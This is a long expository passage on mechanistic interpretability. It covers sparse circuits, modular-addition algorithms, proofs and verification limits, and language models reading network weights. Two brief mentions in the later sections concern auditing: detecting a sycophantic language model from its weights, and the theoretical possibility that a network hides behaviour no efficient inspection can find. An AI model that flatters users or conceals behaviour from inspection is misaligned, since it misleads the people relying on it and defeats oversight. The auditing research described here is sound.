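A developer who can train a new network can avoid much of this work by making its connections sparse from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually lowered the number kept as training went on. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each remaining weight is already a simple piece that connects one sending unit to one receiving unit.

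The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the correct quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could perform it while everything else stayed at its average activity. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary, dense model with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

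The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Four central parts of this circuit have 41 connections in total, so most of their connections serve other purposes.

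Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about inputs outside the original task is better evidence for the circuit than reproducing the answers used to find it.

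*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the models' true computations. The six-component explanation of "her" suggests how this could happen, because Gao and colleagues also suppressed everything outside a circuit at once. The successful bracket prediction supports that one mechanism, but it doesn't show that all 20 circuits are faithful. Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

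At a fixed size, making a model sparser worsens its predictions. Making it wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider sparse models very inefficient and unlikely to match the most capable models. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says weight sparsity is a straightforward way to exclude interference weights but comes at "a terrible cost" in training. To apply the approach to existing models, the team has begun training sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned maps between their activities, but those results are preliminary.

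### Testing explanations of single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may matter elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe where in a model's usual text a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, found the positions where the output changed most, and asked a language model to write short Python rules describing those positions. For example, one rule was true at the words "import" and "from".

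To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule was true. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_{\text{rule}}$ the loss in this test, then

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

They also did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the rule was false. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule is true reduces the rise to 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If keeping it only where the rule is false reduces the rise to 0.0008, reverse recovery is 0.2. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 and a reverse recovery of at most 0.25, and this one meets both thresholds. It also had to be false for at least half of the positions, since a rule that is always true would recover everything.

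The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The last column includes only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
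| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori trained the two story models with the same architecture, so they make the fairest comparison. Sparsity increased the reliable pass rate more than sixfold, but over 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model still failed. Weights with larger effects passed more often, and about a quarter of them passed reliably in the sparse models. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but didn't change the order of the four models.

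The pieces in this test are the network's own weights, so only their scores can change between runs. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between weights. In Pythia-70m only 47% did, and most of the rest depended on which text the researchers used. All the samples came from the same kind of text, so the results don't show whether the rules would hold on a different kind.

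The pass rates don't measure how much sparsity reduces model quality. The sparse models had losses of 2.34 on Python code and 2.98 on simple stories, but measuring the reduction would require comparing each model with an equally large dense one on the same text.

Some failures may come from the rules rather than the weights. The rules used only a token and its close neighbours, so they would fail for a weight that matters only inside an unclosed string. A rule that passes describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. A weight that matters at "import" could make a module name more likely or some other word less likely, and the same rule would fit both.

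## Checking that a reading is right

A reading can fit the evidence that suggested it and still be wrong. The table lists five further checks, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the weights from the reading | Readings that omit something the weights pass on | Other encoders that rebuild the same weights |
| Predict outputs on new inputs | Readings that fit only the inputs used to find them | A wrong algorithm with the right outputs |
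| Predict the effect of an ablation or edit | Quantities that are present but unused | Different algorithms that depend on the same parts |
| Write a program that matches the network, mistakes included | Descriptions with vague or missing steps | A program that differs on untested inputs |
| Prove a bound over all inputs | More exceptions than the bound allows | Exceptions within the bound, and other algorithms that meet it |

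Networks trained on modular addition are a good place to compare these checks, because several teams have read them closely and disagreed.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU units to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and much later began to answer nearly all the others correctly.

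Nanda and colleagues used the weights and activities to work out an algorithm that places the numbers on a circle and adds their angles. Let *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency.

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention and ReLU layers combine these values into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)), using identities such as

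$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* the score

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is correct, but with a single frequency some wrong answers score almost as high. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is almost a full turn of 113 steps. The trained network adds the scores for the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores 1.4.

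To check the last step, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the matrix that leads from the 512 units to the 113 scores, using only a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. These ten waves over the possible answers are the encoders in *W* = *ED*. The part of the matrix they miss contains at most about 0.003% of the squared weight. Each of the ten decoders gives a function of *a* and *b*, and a multiple of cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) accounts for 93–98% of that function's variance. Reading the decoders worked here, but the researchers already knew the network's task.

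They also replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of the five waves, which required fitting only five numbers. The sum accounted for 95% of the variance in the scores, and the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while ablating all the others slightly improved it.

### Two formulas for one task

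These results did not settle how the network combines *a* and *b*. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on remainders after division by 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. Both kinds learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used the algorithm above, which they called the Clock, while the one with constant attention used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

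The Pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right]$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the points for *a* and *b*. The average gives half the angle of the sum, so the ReLU layer has to double it. The score for *c* becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

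The extra factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the positions of 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do those of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

To compare the formulas, Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's embedding. The Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the scores, and the Pizza formula for 99%. An analyst who tried only the Clock formula might have accepted it. Varying *a* − *b* while keeping the sum fixed is a more informative test, because the correct answer's score should then change only under the Pizza formula. With one circle left, the network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of *a* −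 *b*, as the Pizza formula predicts.

Zhong and colleagues ran the ReLU layer on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but this test doesn't explain how the layer does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) addresses that question by describing the layer as performing numerical integration.

### Later readings of the same networks

The distinction between Clock and Pizza has since come into question. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, modelled the total input to each unit in the first ReLU layer as

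$$\cos(wa + \varphi) + \cos(wb + \varphi')$$

If the two phases φ and φ′ are equal, a group of units with the same frequency receives only the sum of the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the same flat disc in a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group's inputs. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the phases were usually nearly equal with either kind of attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in ordinary training.

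In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) described the networks more abstractly. Each unit responds when the answer belongs to a certain set of numbers, and the network combines these sets to find the answer. The Chinese remainder theorem similarly identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. At this level, Clock and Pizza are two implementations of the same algorithm. The theory also predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, which held in networks trained on a wide range of moduli.

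The circles, the small set of frequencies and the sum of waves at the output have held up, but the middle step is still disputed. Ablating whole frequencies cannot settle the dispute, because the Clock and Pizza algorithms both need them.

The choice of encoders matters as much here as it did for a single weight matrix. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) writes the numbers as powers of one fixed number and arranges them by exponent. For remainders after division by 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents, so the waves that suit addition become useful again.

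Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained to combine permutations. One team described the learned algorithm as matrix multiplication, but another trained networks under the same conditions and found units that detect cosets, which are equally sized, non-overlapping sets of permutations. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) cites the dispute as a reminder that experts can disagree about what a model has learned.

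### Programs that match the network

Writing a program forces an analyst to specify every step. But the program must also reproduce the network's mistakes, or it may just be another solution to the same task. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, on which analysts can practise. The networks in one family read a sequence of numbers, one at a time, and have to give the position of the second-largest.

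The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has ten parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers. ARC also built a perfect version by hand. After the hand-built network reads the first number, $x_0$, its two ReLU units have the activities max(0, $x_0$) and max(0, −$x_0$), the same pair as in the worked example of factoring. At the next step, the connection weights decode −$x_0$ and $x_0$ from this pair, and the second number, $x_1$, is added to the first unit's input and subtracted from the second's. The activities become max(0, $x_1$ − $x_0$) and max(0, $x_0$ − $x_1$), and the sign of their difference shows which number is smaller.

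The trained network does nearly the same, but for some inputs it weights the two numbers slightly unequally, by about one part in 2,048. From this, ARC calculated that the network should fail on about one input in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Measuring such a low rate by random testing takes tens of thousands of samples.

A network with 432 parameters proved much harder. It has 16 units, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC found a unit that tracks the largest number so far, and others that track the largest number with one position left out. It used this idea to design a network with 22 units that is right 99% of the time. But most of the trained network's units have no known counterpart in the design, so the design doesn't explain how the trained network solves the task or why it fails on nearly 5% of inputs.

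ARC judges an explanation of a network by the estimate it gives of the network's accuracy. In practice, this estimate should be at least as precise as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. For full understanding, ARC uses a stricter standard. It measures in bits how surprising the facts in the explanation are, then adds any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy. The total should not exceed the bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The explanation of the ten-parameter network uses about 40 bits, 22 of them for the near-equality of the weights on the two numbers. ARC believes it more or less fully understands a network with 32 parameters, but would consider matching random sampling on the 432-parameter network a major breakthrough.

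### Turning a reading into a proof

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used readings of small transformers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Each transformer received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to return the largest. The team trained 151 of these transformers from different random starting points and tried 102 proof strategies on each.

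The networks have one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences, without using any of this information. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but the computation grows very quickly with sequence length.

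The reading makes shorter proofs possible. Suppose the largest number and the last number in a sequence are fixed, and the other positions contain distractors. Attention averages the contributions of the positions, so a mixture of distractors can't do more harm than the worst distractor alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. Grouping small numbers together can shorten the proof further, as can replacing the matrix that controls attention with a rank-one matrix that depends only on the size of the attended number.

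| Proof strategy | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same proof without one regrouping step | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A short proof with a cruder bound on one path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

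The bounds become looser because a proof must use the worst case for anything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the correct answer's lead is the sum of two parts, which are 5 and −4 on some inputs and −4 and 5 on the others. The lead is always 1, so the network is always right. But a proof that bounds each part separately must allow for both being −4 at once, which would make the lead −8, so it can't certify any of the answers. The regrouping step in the table keeps more of these related quantities together, which doubled the bound.

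Small unexplained errors can also compound. The attention matrix is a product of several matrices, and when Gross and colleagues approximated each one separately, the worst-case error for the product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. A poor bound therefore doesn't prove a reading false, because it may only mean that nobody knows why the actual error is so much smaller than the worst case. Still, among proofs of the same kind and length, the bound was generally tighter for networks whose attention matrix was closer to the rank-one form that the reading assumed.

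If accuracy is all that matters, testing a few thousand random sequences would give, with 95% confidence, a tighter bound than most of these proofs. The proofs offer certainty and can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for judging accuracy and simplicity together, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that later studies obtained useful bounds for modular addition and other group operations. More detailed explanations again gave better bounds. But researchers wrote these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using them on larger models. The paper suggests starting from crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and use the same features across several layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues provable guarantees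 for automatically discovered circuits.

### How many explanations pass

Even a network small enough to search completely can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when two binary inputs differ. They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of the network's units and connections that links inputs to output. A circuit passed if it always gave the correct answer with the rest of the network removed.

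In one network, 85 circuits passed. Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to interpret each unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit its activity. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could carry out the steps. They counted a match if replacing the units' activity with activity from another run always had the effect expected from the algorithm. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

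As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four didn't reduce it further. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one either.

The six components that could produce "her" showed that running a circuit on its own is a lenient test. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving out the other parts, which would rule out some of the 85 circuits. But incompatible algorithms also passed the stricter test of replacing activity between runs.

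Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. This is reasonable for someone with a specific use in mind, as long as the tests cover that use. The tests matter because two explanations that give the same predictions on every test so far may still predict different results for the next edit to the network.

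Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, give a reason to worry less about differences between circuits. They extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits contained different connections, even when they repeated the search with equally common words. However, connections found with words of one frequency also worked for words of other frequencies. In the four larger models, the connections that most circuits shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

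The circuit search therefore seems to pick one of many interchangeable sets of connections rather than reveal a separate mechanism for each kind of word. As a control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to use two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. They didn't look for differences between positions in the text or between features inside a component. Their results also don't show which algorithm the shared core carries out, so the competing interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted remain a problem.

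The way researchers test a circuit can hide such differences. Many keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, even those the search rejected. This raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by up to 85 percentage points. An analyst who claims that particular connections matter should test only those connections.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared thousands of separately trained recurrent networks and found that networks can perform a task equally well with very different internal solutions. An explanation that passes every check on one network therefore still needs to be checked on others.

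### The cost of certainty

Even a simple question about all inputs can be hard to answer, such as whether any input in a given range can push an output above some limit. Once we know which ReLU units are on, the network is linear, and we can answer the question quickly with standard methods. But 100 units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, too many to check one by one.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this kind of question is NP-complete and identifies the number of ReLU units as the source of the difficulty. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can answer every such question in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. For example, if *x*, *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1, then

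$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y - z)$$

is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding up many such conditions gives an output that reaches its maximum only if some input satisfies them all, and finding such an input is a famously hard problem.

The 2021 proof also used units without a nonlinearity, but *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks with only ReLU units. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that two ReLU units can replace one such unit, as the pair in the worked example of factoring could pass on *x* unchanged. In theory, a network can even contain hidden behaviour that no efficient inspection would find.

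These results concern the hardest cases, and verification programs solve many others. If the range of inputs is small, most units may stay on or off throughout, which leaves far fewer patterns to consider. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used such programs to prove limits on how far sparse autoencoders and transcoders could depart from the layers they replace when synonyms replaced words in a sentence.

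For a sparse autoencoder in an early layer of GPT-2, the proved limit on the error was typically below 1 for every number in the layer's activity. An error of that size is still large, because replacing words with synonyms changes the activity by about as much. The gap was wider in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 with verification in mind reduced the proved limit by about 90%.

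Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately because the programs can't yet follow a whole range of inputs through a full language model. They estimated the range of activity at each layer from examples. Their proofs therefore cover the substitute for one layer within that estimated range, but not the model's full computation from words to output.

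## Asking a language model to read the weights

In nearly all the readings so far, a person interpreted the weights by choosing encoders, labelling features or writing proofs. A general-purpose language model can now attempt the whole interpretation. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read a small network's weights as text and identify the task the network had learned. For one network with 17,253 weights, it correctly identified the game as Breakout, with 99% confidence. The researchers call this kind of work weight-space programming, a term that also covers repairing networks and writing new ones without training.

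### Eight experiments under different rules

The post describes eight experiments, and the model could do much more in some than in others. Willison (2026) argues in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that reading weights unaided and working on them with code should be treated separately, and reports that another developer, Matthew Honnibal, called the post misleading for mixing the two. The table combines details from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) and *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026).

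| Task | What the model could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four networks play | Weights only | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shapes that three image generators draw | Weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language and copying heads of three small language models | Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right in all three models |
| Repair a network that fails to drive a car over a ramp | Weights only | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
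| Write networks for three small video games | Rules and source code only | Better than the researchers' longest-trained networks on one game |
| Write a network that plays Go on a small board | Python and up to 50 batches of games | 70–79% of games won against a trained network of equal size |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two language models | Python, then attention patterns as well | 0 of 4 from the weights, 3 of 3 with attention patterns |
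| Improve a small language model at mathematics | Python and up to 50 forward passes | From 7.9% to 48.1% on a standard test |

The main evidence that the model can read weights without tools is therefore in the first two rows, which cover seven networks. The copying heads are better evidence of analysis, because the researchers could check the answer by measuring the heads. GPT-6 Astra found them by multiplying weight matrices as Elhage and colleagues do, although the prompt didn't suggest this method.

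The improvement in mathematics is weaker evidence that a model can read weights than its size suggests. The small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, often repeats itself until it runs out of space. GPT-6 Astra traced the loops to one direction that two layers write, and subtracted it from 0.016% of the weights. Kundu gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to 58.1% by changing only the output stage. One of its changes, which just makes the choice of words more random, raised the score to about 21% by itself. Edits in two different places worked about equally well, so a successful edit doesn't show that the diagnosis behind it was the only possible one.

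### What the first layer gives away

Each game network takes a 10 by 10 grid with several channels as input, and the prompt listed what each channel contained, such as the player's position or moving objects. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used only three lines of Python to measure the size of the weights from each cell and plot them as a heatmap. In the Breakout network, the large weights in the player's channel lie along the bottom row, where the paddle moves, so someone who knows the game could recognise it from the heatmap.

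Training produces the picture because weights from a cell that is always empty stay near their small starting values, as do the outgoing weights of any unit that is never active.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asking each model about each of the four networks three times. Each model named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depend on the weights. But shuffling also destroys the picture in the first layer, so this control can't show whether the models read anything besides that picture.

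Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the original experiment had not used, and asked GPT-6 Astra about each one three times. It recovered the layout in every run. In Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game each time. An earlier network, trained for ten million steps instead of a billion, used just six of the holes. GPT-6 Astra found only those six and called the game a treasure hunt.

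GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the mechanics. In this version of Whac-A-Mole, the player hits a mole by choosing the "do nothing" action. The model answered that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids doing nothing. In another game, an asteroid falls towards a spaceship that shoots at it. The model described a player who steers down past moving hazards to a moving target. This is nearly right, but the model called the game Frogger all three times and never identified the hazards as the ship's shots.

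The network only turns a board into a move, so its weights needn't contain some of these game mechanics, such as the fact that the ship fires the hazards. However, the move it makes next to a mole is part of the function it computes, and the reading was wrong about it.

The best reasoning was about the third game, in which the player never leaves the middle row and uses "up" and "down" to shoot. In one of three runs, GPT-6 Astra noted that these two actions have strong, specialised weights although the player never moves vertically, and inferred that they fire at targets above and below. It gave this answer 64% confidence. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch.

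### A network turned back into a program

Goworek and colleagues also wanted a complete account of one network, a Breakout player that GPT-6 Astra had written. They gave its weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to GPT-6 Astra, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both models could use code to analyse the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. In both readings, two units register the ball's direction, four others compute where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle to that spot. The bricks don't affect the network's moves. The two models also translated three weaker written networks, one of which averaged only one point, and the programs again matched the networks in every state tested, reproducing their mistakes.

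This is one of the more demanding checks on a reading, but the network was unusually easy to read. GPT-6 Astra designed a strategy and then translated it into weights, using only 815 of the 20,486 available. Many of those weights were so large that the units worked as on-off switches. A Breakout network that learned by trial and error uses nearly all its weights, and their median size is 0.08. The trained network that ARC could not fully explain has only 432 parameters. Recovering a program from a network whose weights were designed therefore doesn't show that one can be recovered from a trained network of similar size.

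### Structure from the weights, names from memory

Kundu repeated the original experiments with Claude Opus 5.5, new networks and more attempts, and set the grading rules beforehand. One experiment used three small language models, one trained on Python code, one on Japanese in Roman letters, and one on English. Claude received only their middle layers, and could run code on the weights but could not run the models.

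In all 15 runs, Claude included the head that copies earlier text. Every head it named as a copying head also scored higher in Kundu's measurements than every head it left out. But when asked which language the model had learned, it answered "English" all 15 times, so it was right only for the English model. It had found a useful clue, that the Python model distinguishes about 75 to 100 characters compared with 26 to 38 in the others, but it explained every estimate as English.

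The same division appears with Kundu's Atari networks, which take the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of a grid. Claude correctly identified the bytes with the largest weights, then named them using published memory maps, presumably seen in its training data. It identified the game in 14 of 20 attempts. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but recalled no map that fitted them, and it named the wrong game all five times.

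In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) designed a control to separate the two. He gave Claude Opus 5.5, without tools, the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. One was trained on CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual label order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. The last layer's weights separate these two groups, and Claude named the dataset with 90% confidence.

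Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network was as accurate as before. Claude grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but said that the groups matched the usual order. It named the outputs from its memory of that order, not from the weights, so it called the automobile and truck outputs deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

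A satellite-image classifier with 99.57% accuracy gave a similar result. Claude found a feature for dark green and correctly linked it to output 4. That output means "trees", but Claude decided that the images were animal photographs and that output 4 was "frog".

Ahmed ran most of these tests only once, and following 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader. The results show how Claude filled the gaps under those conditions, but they don't rule out that it could trace a computation from input to output.

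### Questions that the weights settle

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) provides the best evidence so far. It introduces WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks, such as reporting a property of a network, repairing it or merging it with another. Each task has at least three instances, usually with different networks. GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own analysis programs and run the network up to 50 times, but it could not train anything or fit numbers to the network's outputs. The learned networks had at most about 400,000 parameters, so size is unlikely to explain a failure.

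Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani sorted the instances by what determines the correct answer. The last column of the table includes only the tasks that require identifying a property of a network without changing the network.

| What determines the answer | Passed, all tasks | Passed, reading tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | 448 of 448 | 40 of 40 |
| The weights and a statistical model stated in the task | 256 of 271 | 20 of 20 |
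| Behaviour on real data that the model doesn't receive | 514 of 742 | 65 of 126 |
| Total | 1,218 of 1,461 | 125 of 186 |

In one task, a language model must say exactly how many steps pass before each of a recurrent network's four outputs repeats. The network has 23 ReLU units and runs without input, and its weights determine the answer. Running the network doesn't help much, because one run covers 1,024 steps and the answer can exceed 10¹³.

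GPT-6 Astra first rescaled the units, which doesn't change what a ReLU network computes, until every weight was a whole number. It could then recognise pairs of units as counters, each of which returns to its starting value after a fixed number of steps. Other units are detectors that fire when several counters have particular values at the same time.

Suppose two counters have periods 4 and 6. A detector fires if the step number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 6. That happens at steps 9, 21, 33 and so on, every 12 steps. If the detector needs remainders of 1 and 2 instead, it never fires, because the step number would have to be both odd and even. In general, the conditions

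$$t \equiv a \pmod m, \qquad t \equiv b \pmod n$$

can hold together only if the greatest common divisor of *m* and *n* divides *a* − *b*. They then hold together once every lcm(*m*, *n*) steps, where lcm is the least common multiple. This is a general form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

In one of the networks, two counters with periods 152 and 428 coincide every 16,264 steps. Four more counters follow in a chain and multiply this period by 488, 234, 66 and 220 in turn, so the last output repeats only once every 26,966,815,349,760 steps. GPT-6 Astra answered all 20 instances correctly without running any of the networks. The calculation covers behaviour that no test would reach, and a person can check each step.

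In another task, the model must find the largest output that a network with at least six hidden layers can produce, and an input that produces it. The largest value is on a narrow spike that random inputs miss, and the model isn't told about the spike. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 instances. It merged duplicate units, removed units that can never switch on, and used exact fractions to solve the small problem that remained, which gave a proof covering all allowed inputs.

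However, a program had generated both sets of networks, so they contained exact parts for an analyst to find. GPT-6 Astra passed all 478 instances with generated weights in the benchmark, while 241 of its 243 failures involved weights that a network had learned from data. Learned weights alone didn't make a task hard. The model failed 31% of the instances with learned weights when the answer depended on unseen data, but only 6% when it didn't.

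### When the answer depends on data

A network's file may contain traces of the input distribution, even though that distribution is not part of the weights. Many networks have normalization layers, which store the mean and variance that each signal had during training and use them to rescale it.

In one WEBench task, a classifier has to recognise cat and dog breeds in photographs from which 3 to 7 of the 12 colour values in every 2 by 2 block of pixels are missing. GPT-6 Astra had to adapt the weights without seeing a photograph. Filling in a missing value requires knowing how it usually varies with the others, and the stored variances provide this. If a first-layer unit has weights $a_k$ and the colour values have covariance matrix *C*, the variance of the unit's weighted sum is

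$$\sigma_k^2 = a_k^{\top} C\, a_k$$

Suppose the network stores a variance of 1 for each of two colour values and 3.6 for their sum. The variance of a sum is the two variances plus twice the covariance, so the covariance is 0.8. If the second value is missing, its best linear estimate is its mean plus 0.8 times the amount by which the first value exceeds its own mean.

With 12 colour values, *C* has 78 unknown entries, and the 96 units of the first layer give 96 equations, enough to determine all of them. GPT-6 Astra solved the equations and wrote its estimates into the first layer's weights. It passed 49 of 50 instances, meaning that the edited network gave the same breed as the original on at least 68.8% of the test photographs. The stored statistics were enough for this task, but they describe only means and pairwise relations, so they can't show what a particular breed looks like.

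GPT-6 Astra had to make up for that with assumptions, which it often did not check. In one family of tasks, it had to rewrite the last layer of a 20-breed classifier so that the network recognised ten pairs of similar breeds instead. It failed all ten instances of this task, each time giving every pair the average, or nearly the average, of the two breeds' weights.

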